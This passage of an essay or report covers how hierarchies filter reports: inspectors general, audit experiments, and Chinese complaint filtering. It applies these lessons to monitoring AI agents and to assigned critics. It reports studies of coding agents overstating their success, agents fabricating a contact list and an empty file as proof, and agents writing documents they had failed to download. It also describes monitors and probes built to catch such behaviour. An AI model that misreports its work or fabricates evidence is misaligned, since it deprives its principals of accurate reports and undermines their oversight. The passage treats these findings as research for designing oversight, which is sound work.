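The services also have uniformed inspectors general, but an Army inspector general in the field serves on the staff of a commander, who directs the inspections and receives the findings. This arrangement helps the inspector tell a general what her battalions are hiding from her, but makes it hard to report the general herself. Allegations against senior officers therefore go to a higher office. Federal law forbids reprisals against service members who complain to an inspector general.

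In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that he was overhauling this system, which he said people had "weaponized", and that there would be no more anonymous complaints. His concern about delay was reasonable, since an open investigation can hold up an innocent officer's promotion for a long time. But a ban on anonymity deters frightened people as well as malicious ones, and Detert and Treviño's interviews suggest that fear is already a large obstacle for employees dealing with senior leaders.

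At the time, the department's own inspector general was investigating Hegseth for discussing air strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. The office published its report in December 2025 and found that he had created a risk to the operation and its pilots. So the inspectors could still report against the head of their department. But Hegseth declined an interview, and a right to see all records does not help when records have not been kept. The department supplied only some of the messages, so the inspectors relied on the copy that *The Atlantic* had published.

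### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Donald Trump removed 17 inspectors general, by the Washington Examiner's count (*Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*). They learned of their removal from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed. Their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

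Under the Act, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice of such a removal and a substantive reason for each case. Trump gave neither. Eight of the inspectors, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, sued.

The government's lawyers answered that the president may remove inspectors "at any time and with no preconditions", as AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports. They pointed out that the Act puts the duty to notify Congress and the power to remove inspectors in separate sentences. In a brief supporting Eric Soskin, a former inspector general, the conservative legal group America First Legal argued on constitutional grounds that presidents can by default remove the officials they appoint, and that protecting inspectors from removal would make the executive branch less accountable.

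Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that the president could then notify Congress, wait 30 days and remove them again. She postponed deciding on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission.

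The Court decided the case on 29 June 2026, holding by six votes to three that Congress may not restrict the president to removing commissioners "for cause" (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the ruling does not directly address lower-ranking officers. It also leaves room for argument about inspectors general, because the Act requires a president to give a reason for removing them but allows almost any reason. In July 2026 both sides were preparing to ask Reyes for a final judgment, and the inspectors had won no relief.

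The notice rule therefore gives Congress a month to object to a removal but does not block it, so the rule's value depends on whether Congress would use that time. When a president skips the notice, a court can declare the removal unlawful, but that does not bring back the investigations the inspector would have continued.

The case also shows that inspectors are independent only of people who cannot dismiss them. A cabinet secretary cannot dismiss an inspector general whom the president appointed, but the president can. This arrangement suits a president who wants to know what his departments hide from him, since he can also replace an inspector who does the job badly. Congress and the public read the same reports, but they cannot safely rely on them for information about the president, because he can remove an inspector whose reports embarrass him.

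### What the prospect of an audit changed

Inspectors often count their investigations or the money they say they saved, but neither figure shows what would have happened without them. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, reports a better measure from an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Officials in a randomly chosen group of villages were told beforehand that government auditors would certainly examine the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

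When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them and estimated what each road had really cost. Olken compared these estimates with what the villages had reported spending. The share of money missing was about eight percentage points lower where officials had expected an audit. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

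The experiment bears directly on filtered reporting because it measured the gap between reports and the facts. The accounts became more accurate mainly because officials had less theft to hide. The auditors worked for a national agency rather than for the villages.

### When the inspector becomes the filter

Inspectors can't report everything, so they have to choose what to pass on. If the people they inspect control their careers, those choices will tend to suit the people being inspected. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) uses leaked emails from a monitoring office in China to compare what the office collected with what it passed upward.

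The office was the Communist Party's propaganda department in a prefecture, an administrative level between county and province. Part of its job was to read complaints that citizens posted online and report them to the province. The department had a reporting line to its provincial counterpart, but the prefecture's own party leaders decided whether to promote its head, and many of the complaints were about those leaders or their friends.

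Pan and Chen extracted 1,412 distinct complaints from the department's reports for January to November 2014. Some of these reports had gone to the province and others had stayed in the prefecture. The province received 590 of the complaints, or 42 per cent. Among complaints that accused officials of wrongdoing, the share that reached the province depended on which officials they accused.

| Accused of wrongdoing | Complaints collected | Sent to the province | Share sent |
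|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties where prefecture leaders had been born or had worked | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

The province thus heard more about misconduct in counties where the leaders had no ties than about ordinary grievances such as smelly rubbish depots. It received about 43 per cent of these ordinary grievances. Complaints against the prefecture made up 5.5 per cent of what the department collected and 2.9 per cent of what it sent.

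Pan and Chen adjusted for several innocent explanations of the difference, including that the department held back matters the prefecture could settle itself, or complaints that rested on hearsay. After these adjustments, the department was still about 21 percentage points less likely to report a complaint upward if it was against the prefecture. The evidence on the connected counties is weaker, since their disadvantage was about 11 points after the same adjustments and was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

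The department also favoured mild complaints. Those with the most positive wording were 51 points more likely to go up than those with the most negative. Complaints about problems affecting a group of people were 46 points less likely to go up than those about one person or household.

The department could achieve this without lying, since the complaints it forwarded were real. Its superiors evaluated it partly on how many complaints it gathered and whether it reported regularly. It did not need to delete many complaints either, as 84 per cent were on websites that the prefecture could not censor, where provincial officials could have read them. Pan and Chen infer that these officials were not looking, since a department that expected to be caught would probably have been more careful.

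This evidence comes from one prefecture and one channel, and the province may have learned of some scandals by telephone. Nobody had verified the accusations. But the arrangement behind the filtering is common. Chinese propaganda departments generally depend on local leaders for promotion, and in 45 of the 54 prefectures that Pan and Chen sampled, local and provincial leaders were at the same career stages as in this one.

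A simple safeguard follows from how they found the pattern. A provincial official who drew 50 complaints at random from the websites each month and checked how many had arrived would soon have noticed which ones were missing. The American rule against editing an inspector's report would not have helped, because here the inspector did the filtering.

### Whom a monitor agent works for

A monitor agent has no career to protect, but somebody still decides whether it runs, what it reads and who receives its reports. If the orchestrator makes these decisions, the monitor is in much the same position as the prefecture's propaganda department.

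Control over a monitor starts with its credentials, the accounts and permissions it uses to access files and logs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend that every agent have its own identity and a specified set of permissions, and that agents not share accounts. A monitor that uses the orchestrator's account can see only what the orchestrator can see, and an orchestrator that manages the account can shut the monitor out, as the American departments did with their dismissed inspectors. Most monitoring requires only permission to read records, not to change them.

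The monitor should also fetch the transcripts itself instead of relying on excerpts from the orchestrator. (Even a complete transcript may contain much that the worker itself wrote, which limits what any reader of it can establish.)

A monitor's instructions can repeat an error made by the orchestrator. If the principal asks for a report on all of a company's suppliers but the orchestrator tells its workers to cover only the ten largest, a monitor that compares each worker's result with that worker's instructions will find nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues call this a task verification gap and recommend checking the system's final output against the user's original request. So the software should give the monitor that request word for word.

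A monitor agent needs computing time to read long transcripts. If that time comes out of the orchestrator's budget for the task, an orchestrator that economises will order fewer or shorter checks. A fixed monitoring allowance set by the principal avoids this, much as a separate budget line does for an inspector general.

Alerts should go to a person who can act on them. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and reverse its actions. They also warn that reviewers who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest planting known errors in the stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. This test would also show whether the monitor's alerts reach anyone.

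### Checking each claim against the record

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate how much a well-placed monitor would find. The study examined SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each and kept the 435 reports that described work the agent had done. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the transcript up to that point, and another verified the results.

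Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it asserted more than the record established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

This standard is stricter than Guo and colleagues', because one wrong detail can fail a report on a successful task. But Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work rather than tasks designed to go wrong, so their figure is a better guide to what developers actually receive, at least developers like these, who work on public projects and had agreed to have their sessions logged. The figure may be somewhat low, because claims that the records could not settle did not count as unfaithful.

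To learn what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69 per cent of them the agent had overstated its success, usually after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but it had relied on a health check of the old version.

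Few of the cases in this collection were outright inventions. False statements about whether or when the agent had taken some action made up 4 per cent. But users can object only to false claims they notice, so the collection leaves out any that deceived them completely.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, a monitor based on the language model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the transcript that preceded it, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each one with the record. Its instructions reflect the kinds of error found in the 339 cases. For every verdict it quotes the evidence and gives a reason, so a reviewer can check it. The researchers compared it with a baseline that used the same model and records but had only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

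FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06 per cent, against 80.42 for the baseline. The measure combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

FaithDetector identifies unfaithful claims with a precision of 90.93 per cent and a recall of 86.98 per cent, for an F1 of 88.91. Its F1 for faithful claims is 97.21. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so it gives unfaithful claims as much weight as faithful ones. This matters because about four-fifths of the claims were faithful. A detector that called every claim faithful would be right 79 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 44.

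The average still does not show the number a principal would care about most. Readers can convert the published rates into counts for the 2,356 claims in the test, of which 484 were unfaithful.

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Baseline | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector missed 13 per cent of the unfaithful claims, while the baseline missed 40 per cent. In one case that the baseline missed, FaithDetector caught an agent claiming that a list had "infinite scroll" when the code loaded more entries only after a button click.

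Some false alarms came from excessive caution. For example, FaithDetector flagged a claim that installing a software package had created a file, because nobody had looked at the file afterwards. Each such alarm takes little effort to handle, but their number grows with the number of reports.

The comparison does not show which part of the design helped, because FaithDetector differed from the baseline in both its list of error types and its step-by-step procedure. Yang and colleagues caution that the human annotations may share errors with the detector. They recommend FaithDetector as an aid to reviewers, but they did not test whether people who see its warnings make better decisions.

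Catching a false claim early would at least save some trouble. When users objected, sorting out the problem took a median of three more user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded activity.

### Reading the model instead of the report

As a language model reads its input, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which determine what it writes next. Earlier research had found that activations contain traces of whether a model's statement is true. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, used activations to detect agents' false reports of completed tasks.

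They took Guo and colleagues' tasks and added similar ones that worked. Three fairly small open models ran them 3,210 times in all, and people labelled 940 of the final reports as falsely claiming completion. At each step of a run, the researchers recorded the activations h at one layer of the model, just before it began to write. They then joined three pieces into a single list, z: the activations from the first step, a weighted average of the two or three steps before the last, and the activations from the last step. From this a simple statistical model, known as a linear probe, computed the risk that the report was false:

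risk = σ(w · z + b).

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled runs, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

On new tasks, the probe beat the best language model judging the same runs from their text by an average of 0.059 in F1 and 0.086 in AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest one. The probe's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probe also tended to show raised risk while the agent was still working, before it had written a report.

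These results do not show that probes are better than the strongest readers of transcripts, because the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, are much weaker than the model behind FaithDetector. Part of the probe's score may also come from detecting that the task is failing, since all the false reports came from tasks that were set up to fail, while many honest ones came from tasks that worked. That cannot explain the whole score, because agents that admitted failure on the broken tasks counted as honest.

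Access is a bigger practical obstacle. Reading activations requires control of the computer the model runs on. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet gets only text, so it would have to rely on the developer to run the probe.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct reports. When the risk rose above 0.5, the software prompted the agent to check whether its evidence supported its progress or its answer. Averaged over two models and three versions of the prompt, the share of false reports fell from 57 to 16 per cent. Simply asking for honesty in the prompt brought the rates down to 38 and 33 per cent in the two models. None of the prompts made the agent audit itself routinely, so some of the remaining improvement may come from the audit rather than from the probe that triggers it.

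In this arrangement, the monitor sends its alert to the suspected agent, which then rewrites its report. This helps if the new version is honest. But if the agent only makes the report more persuasive, the principal never learns about the alert. The software should send the principal both versions and the risk scores.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor helps most when it fails on different cases from the agents it watches. Suppose an orchestrator misses 20 of every 100 false claims, and a monitor working alone would also miss 20. If their failures are independent, only 4 of the 100 get past both. If the monitor misses half of the claims that the orchestrator missed, 10 get past both.

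Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, and that a model acting as judge can make the same errors as the system it evaluates. They cite Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

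That figure concerns exam-style questions, not report checking. It also describes pairs of different models, so buying the monitor from another company would not remove the overlap. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents all relied on the same file even though they ran on different models.

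Two of the results on false reports suggest that a monitor is handicapped less than one might expect by sharing a model with the agent it checks. FaithDetector and its baseline used the same model and the same records, but the one with detailed instructions missed 63 unfaithful claims and the other missed 195. Much of what looks like a model's blind spot may therefore come from vague instructions. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents corrected many of their own false reports once the software prompted them to look again, even though no monitor could have more in common with an agent than the agent itself.

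Neither experiment varied whether the monitor and the worker used the same model, so it is still unclear how much a different model would add. An organisation can measure this on its own work by running two monitors, one built on the workers' model and one on a different model, on a few hundred reports that people have already checked. It would then count the false claims that each monitor misses among those the orchestrator let through.

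## Devil's advocates and assigned critics

Inspectors and monitor agents compare a report with the record behind it. Even if they confirm every line, the principal can still end up with a false belief, because people also draw wrong conclusions from correct facts. Organisations guard against this by assigning critics to argue that the same evidence supports a different conclusion. A devil's advocate argues because he was given the job, whatever he believes, while an authentic dissenter argues because she disagrees.

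An assigned critic does not supply the facts that the hierarchy withheld. In the seal example, a critic who reads that the seal held in nine trials out of ten can ask why everyone ignores the tenth. If he reads only that the tests were "satisfactory", he can object that the word is vague, but he has no evidence to argue from.

### From sainthood to military intelligence

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. Pope Sixtus V created the office, according to *Analytical Tradecraft* (Marchio, 2023), an article on devil's advocacy in American intelligence agencies. It lasted from 1587 until 1983, according to *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). One advocate argued for making a candidate a saint, and the devil's advocate argued against, for instance by claiming that the miracles were fraudulent. Most of those who decided, including the pope, already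 favoured the candidate, so the Church knew it was likely to err towards approval. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it invited someone who actually opposed her, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

After the war of October 1973, which Egypt and Syria began with a surprise attack, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a small unit to challenge its prevailing assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. The directorate created it after a commission of inquiry blamed the failure to foresee the attack largely on the directorate's analysts, who had assumed that Arab states would not attack until they could hope to defeat Israel.

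In September 2023, the prevailing Israeli assessment was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged this four times that month, before Hamas attacked on 7 October, according to a Channel 12 report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He circulated written notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and spoke at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

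These details come from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had reason to show that they had seen the attack coming. He also claims that his notes went to all senior decision-makers, and the published account includes no reply from any of them. If he is right, the warning passed through every layer and changed nothing. It was also hard to act on, because his reasons were diplomatic and a general who agreed with him would still not have known when Hamas would strike or where to send troops. A unit that exists to contradict will presumably also predict some wars that never come, and without a count of those it is hard to judge how much weight the September notes deserved.

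Others in the same organisation had better evidence. Press reports say that military intelligence had held a Hamas plan for a large invasion for more than a year, and that in July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in its signals unit warned that a Hamas exercise had closely followed the plan. Her superiors dismissed the plan as beyond Hamas's abilities. She was several ranks below the leaders, to whom the official critic had access, and a former head of military intelligence maintains that such warnings never reached the top.

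Even a well-placed critic can become less effective. Ellerman (2025), in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, describes how an organisation can domesticate its devil's advocate, so that he questions details but not shared assumptions. Colleagues may intimidate him or dismiss him as a habitual naysayer. They may also stop criticising because they see it as his job. Ellerman recommends rotating the role, which protects the individual and makes it harder for him to settle into a routine.

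### Why pay someone to take a side

The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave a reason in *Advocates* to hire a person to argue one side rather than a neutral investigator to look at both. A neutral investigator's discoveries can cancel each other out, so after making one he is discouraged from looking for a second. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the idea in *Sequential Advocacy* in a form simple enough to work through.

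A principal can expand a programme, close it or leave it alone. Anyone who investigates the case for one of the two changes spends effort worth K and finds hard evidence with probability x. If evidence turns up for only one change, the principal makes that change. If it turns up for both or neither, she leaves the programme alone. She can see the evidence but cannot prove its quality to a court, so she can tie investigators' pay only to her decision.

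Suppose she hires one investigator and pays him w whenever she makes a change. If he investigates one side, he earns w with probability x. If he investigates both, he earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1−x). The second search therefore adds only x(1−2x) to his chance of payment, and he will undertake it only if

w ≥ K / [x(1−2x)].

Now suppose she hires two advocates, one for each change, and pays each of them only if the decision goes her way. If both search, each succeeds with probability x(1−x), so the principal needs to offer each of them only

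w = K / [x(1−x)].

For example, if K = 10 and x = 0.3, the neutral investigator needs a bonus of 83 and on average collects 35 for effort worth 20. The two advocates need a bonus of 48 each and together collect 20, exactly what their effort was worth. If x is 0.5 or more, no payment of this kind will persuade the neutral investigator to search both sides.

Beniers and colleagues then gave the advocates two periods to search. When one finds evidence in the first period, the other can no longer get her own change adopted, so she stops searching unless the principal also pays her when the decision is to leave things alone. Those payments are expensive because they reward advocates who have done nothing. Suppose evidence exists half the time and each search finds existing evidence with probability 0.6, which again makes x 0.3 in the first period. Each advocate then collects about 58 for effort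 worth 17 on average.

The principal can avoid the extra cost by having the advocates search in turn. Once the first has made a case, she can promise the second a bonus of K/x, here 33, for finding evidence that defeats it. Searching in turn takes longer, or gives each side less time to search. Similarly, when European governments set their budgets, the spending ministries argue for money first and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. Most devil's advocates also speak second, but few can expect a bonus for defeating a plan.

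The argument depends on the model's assumption that nobody can forge or hide evidence. This assumption matters a great deal for filtered reporting. An advocate who could invent evidence would be worse than a lazy neutral party, because she would also have a motive to do so.

Disagreement, like money, can motivate people to search for evidence. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, modelled advisers who want the same outcome as the principal but start from different beliefs about the facts. The more an adviser disagrees with the principal, the harder she works to find evidence, but the more she withholds. On balance, the principal should still choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little. An authentic dissenter therefore already has a motive to search that an organisation would otherwise have to pay for.

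### Listening to two biased advisers

Advisers often can't prove what they say. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this case in *A Model of Expertise* (1999). In their model, the truth θ is a number between 0 and 1, such as the right size for a budget. The principal chooses y and loses (y−θ)², so she wants y to equal θ. An adviser with bias b wants y to equal θ + b, and everyone knows b.

A single adviser who knows the truth but wants slightly too much, with b = 1/40, can't credibly give an exact figure, because he would always be tempted to exaggerate a little. At best he can tell the principal which of four ranges contains the truth: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6 or 0.6 to 1. The ranges widen in the direction of his bias. If the truth is 0.3, for example, he wants 0.325, which is equally far from 0.2 and 0.45, the midpoints of the ranges on either side, so he gains nothing by naming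 the higher range.

Krishna and Morgan showed that a second adviser who leans the same way adds nothing, even though he too knows the truth. An adviser who leans the other way helps unless both are so extreme that neither reveals anything. The 2001 version of *A model of expertise* adds that a debate with a chance for rebuttal may reveal the whole truth. These results support the common advice to consult both a hawk and a dove.

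The advice can be wrong when nobody knows how strongly the advisers lean. In *On the Combination of Biased Members*, Shimizu (2023) models a boss who hears from subordinates. They know whether the truth is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. She knows whether each subordinate wants a higher or a lower decision than she does, but not by how much. In the basic case, each bias is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1.

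| Whom the boss hears | Chance that a subordinate lies when the truth is against him | Boss's average payoff (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | −0.250 |
| One subordinate | 71% | −0.207 |
| Two who lean opposite ways | 75% | −0.188 |
| Two who lean the same way | 65% | −0.148 |

Two subordinates who lean the same way serve a boss best, because lying is riskier for them. Suppose both want a higher decision and the truth is 0. If either admits it, the boss believes him, since he has no reason to say 0 falsely. A lie works only if the other subordinate lies too, and then the boss moves all the way to 0.70, further than a mildly biased subordinate wants. When the subordinates lean in opposite directions, the boss discounts conflicting reports and settles on 0.5. Lying is then less risky for a moderate exaggerator, so more of them lie.

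Shimizu proved that the ranking holds for more subordinates and for a wide range of assumptions about their biases. With enough subordinates who lean the same way, the boss's loss shrinks towards zero. But the comparison with Krishna and Morgan is not quite exact, because the truth takes only two values in his model and could lie anywhere on a scale in theirs. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, also found that a second opinion can do harm. A principal who worries enough about extreme advisers she can't recognise may do better to consult only one adviser.

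A devil's advocate fits awkwardly into these models. His colleagues know which way he will argue, whatever the facts. The role makes him an extremist, so the principal learns nothing from the mere fact that he objects. He is useful only for the evidence he can point to, as in the model of paid advocates. An organisation should therefore judge his reasons and ignore how firmly he holds his position.

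### Role-play against real disagreement

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether groups respond to an assigned critic as they do to a real one. In her first experiment, described in a first-person account in Spirituality & Health, four people sat at a table behind partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands of $75,000. Everyone favoured less than $150,000.

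Each participant believed that she was reading the others' messages, but the researchers had written them all. In one version, everybody agreed with her. In another, a group member argued for high compensation because that was his opinion. In a third, he gave the same arguments because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

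People who had faced an authentic dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held, so the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves.

One explanation is that the group assumed the advocate was insincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) examined this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. The devil's advocate's own view was unknown in one version, the opposite of what she argued in another, and known to match her argument in a third. Only an authentic dissenter, using the same script, led people to propose more and better solutions. Even the sincere devil's advocate had no significant effect, although she differed from the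 authentic dissenter only in having been asked to speak.

Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because nobody can change that person's mind. That sounds right, but the experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups made the right decision, and a jury that considers both sides evenly can still reach the wrong verdict.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) measured how often groups made the right decision. The 135 three-person groups in their analysis had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. In most groups, no member saw the full list. All three knew every good point of the weaker candidates, but those candidates' bad points and most of C's good points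 were split among the members. C therefore looked worse than the others to each member, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

The researchers asked for everyone's preference first and then formed groups with different mixtures of opinion.

| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
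| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone in the group was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. A lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. A critic who adds no facts of his own may therefore still prompt others in the room to mention facts they have not yet shared, but he cannot bring out facts known only to people lower in the organisation.

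The benefit of mistaken dissent is less certain than the benefit of having someone who is right. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent only just reached statistical significance, and 26 per cent is about what the groups would have achieved by choosing at random. The researchers also could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because they had to work with the preferences people actually had. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit from mistaken dissent.

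All the dissent in that experiment was authentic. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) tested authentic dissent together with assigned dissent. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course. Participants first chose individually how to divide money between two options. The researchers then formed groups of three that either agreed or disagreed, and asked one member of some groups to play devil's advocate. Over several decisions, escalation fell in groups that both disagreed and had a devil's advocate. The role seems to have given real disagreement a place in the discussion, but someone who already had doubts may also have played it better.

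Older research is more favourable to devil's advocacy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found that artificial dissent improves group decisions, including Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, report that past studies found devil's advocacy better than relying on an expert's advice without organised conflict. Those studies found the same for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to present a rival plan.

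These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. The older ones compared an assigned critic with no organised criticism, while Nemeth compared him with a real dissenter. Her scripts also held the arguments constant, so that only the speaker's role could make a difference. That was the right way to isolate the effect of sincerity, but it excluded the main practical benefit of appointing a critic, that he may find an objection nobody had thought of. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise another possibility, that such procedures help because they structure the discussion.

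If devil's advocacy works because the advocate prepares, he needs time more than theatrical talent. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth described the investment firm Finchwood Capital, where staff who have settled on a stock must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She considered this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. The interview contains no figures on whether it improves the firm's returns.

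### An AI critic among people

A critic agent is a language model prompted to find fault with a plan, a report or another agent's answer, so its criticism is role-played. A firm can use one in a meeting of people or in a pipeline of agents, and Nemeth's finding may not apply equally to both.

*Voice for the Voiceless* tested an AI devil's advocate in group chats with 96 Koreans in 24 groups of four. In each group, three members played seniors who held the majority view, and one played a junior in the minority. Each group held two discussions, one without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI was a critic that posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the others, the junior could privately send the AI an opinion, which it rephrased and presented as its own.

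The critic that wrote its own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and left participants more satisfied. The critic that spoke for the junior increased participation but made juniors feel less safe and less satisfied. It hid who was speaking, but it also denied juniors credit for their ideas. The seniors' experience hardly changed.

The comparison between the two critics rests on only 24 juniors. The experiment also measured how people felt and took part, not how well they decided. Everybody may like a devil's advocate whom nobody takes seriously, and Nemeth's results give some reason to worry about that. People who read an AI's objection know that the AI has no stake in the matter and that they can't win it over. Choosing a model that reaches the opposite conclusion without prompting would not necessarily help, since a devil's advocate known to be sincere also had no measurable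 effect in Nemeth's second experiment. A principal could keep the label off an objection, but she should not be deceived about where her advice comes from.

### Critics and debaters inside a pipeline

Nemeth found that people held to their views when a role-player challenged them. Language models, such as an orchestrator reading a critic agent's objection, seem more inclined to give way. Vague reviews swayed some of the decisions in Xie and colleagues' peer-review task, and a manager's objections made the reports in Agachan and colleagues' laptop experiment more hedged. Neither experiment used a prompted devil's advocate, but both suggest that a weak objection can lead an agent to abandon a sound answer.

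How much this matters depends on how good the agent already is. Let p be its accuracy before it hears the critic, r the chance that criticism repairs a wrong answer and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Criticism improves accuracy only if

(1 − p)r > ps.

Suppose a critic corrects half of an agent's wrong answers but makes a tenth of its right answers wrong. An agent that was right 50 per cent of the time would improve to 70 per cent, one at 80 per cent would improve only to 82, and one at 95 per cent would fall to 88. These rates are invented, but in general a more accurate agent has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so a critic that helped an earlier model may harm a better one.

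Developers should therefore measure s as well as r, which they can do by running the critic on answers they know to be right. The principal should also receive the first answer and the objection that changed it, just as they should receive the original version of a report that a manager sends back.

In a debate, two agents argue opposite sides, and a third agent or a person decides between them. The theory of paid advocates applies almost literally, because a developer can reward each debater for winning during training. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of that theory, finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents even when a contract can reward the information itself. But the theory assumes that nobody forges evidence, which is a poor assumption for language models. Some agents in Guo and colleagues' experiments failed to download a document and wrote it themselves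 instead, and training a debater to win could make such behaviour worse.

The software can make part of the assumption hold. It can require every factual claim in a debate to quote a worker's report or a transcript, and reject any quotation that doesn't match the original exactly. A debater can still quote selectively, but its opponent then has a reason to supply the missing passage if the debate includes a rebuttal round. The judge should give no weight to unsupported assertions, because a debater that must defend its side whatever the facts corresponds to the extremist in Krishna and Morgan's model.

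Authentic dissent also has a rough counterpart among agents. Several agents can read the same evidence separately and commit to a conclusion before seeing one another's, much as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded preferences before the groups met. If an agent then disagrees, it does so because of how it read the evidence, not because its prompt told it to. Its disagreement is therefore informative, unlike a prompted objection, whether or not it counts as conviction.

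Such agents need a critic even when they agree. Running one only when they disagree would save money, and Greitemeyer and colleagues did find that the procedure helped in divided groups, but this would leave out the most dangerous cases. The pilot-selection groups that agreed at the start almost never found the right candidate, and two language models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer. Ideally, the critic should have to name the missing fact that would change the conclusion, so that the principal can send someone to look for it.

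## Red teams that test what the hierarchy reports

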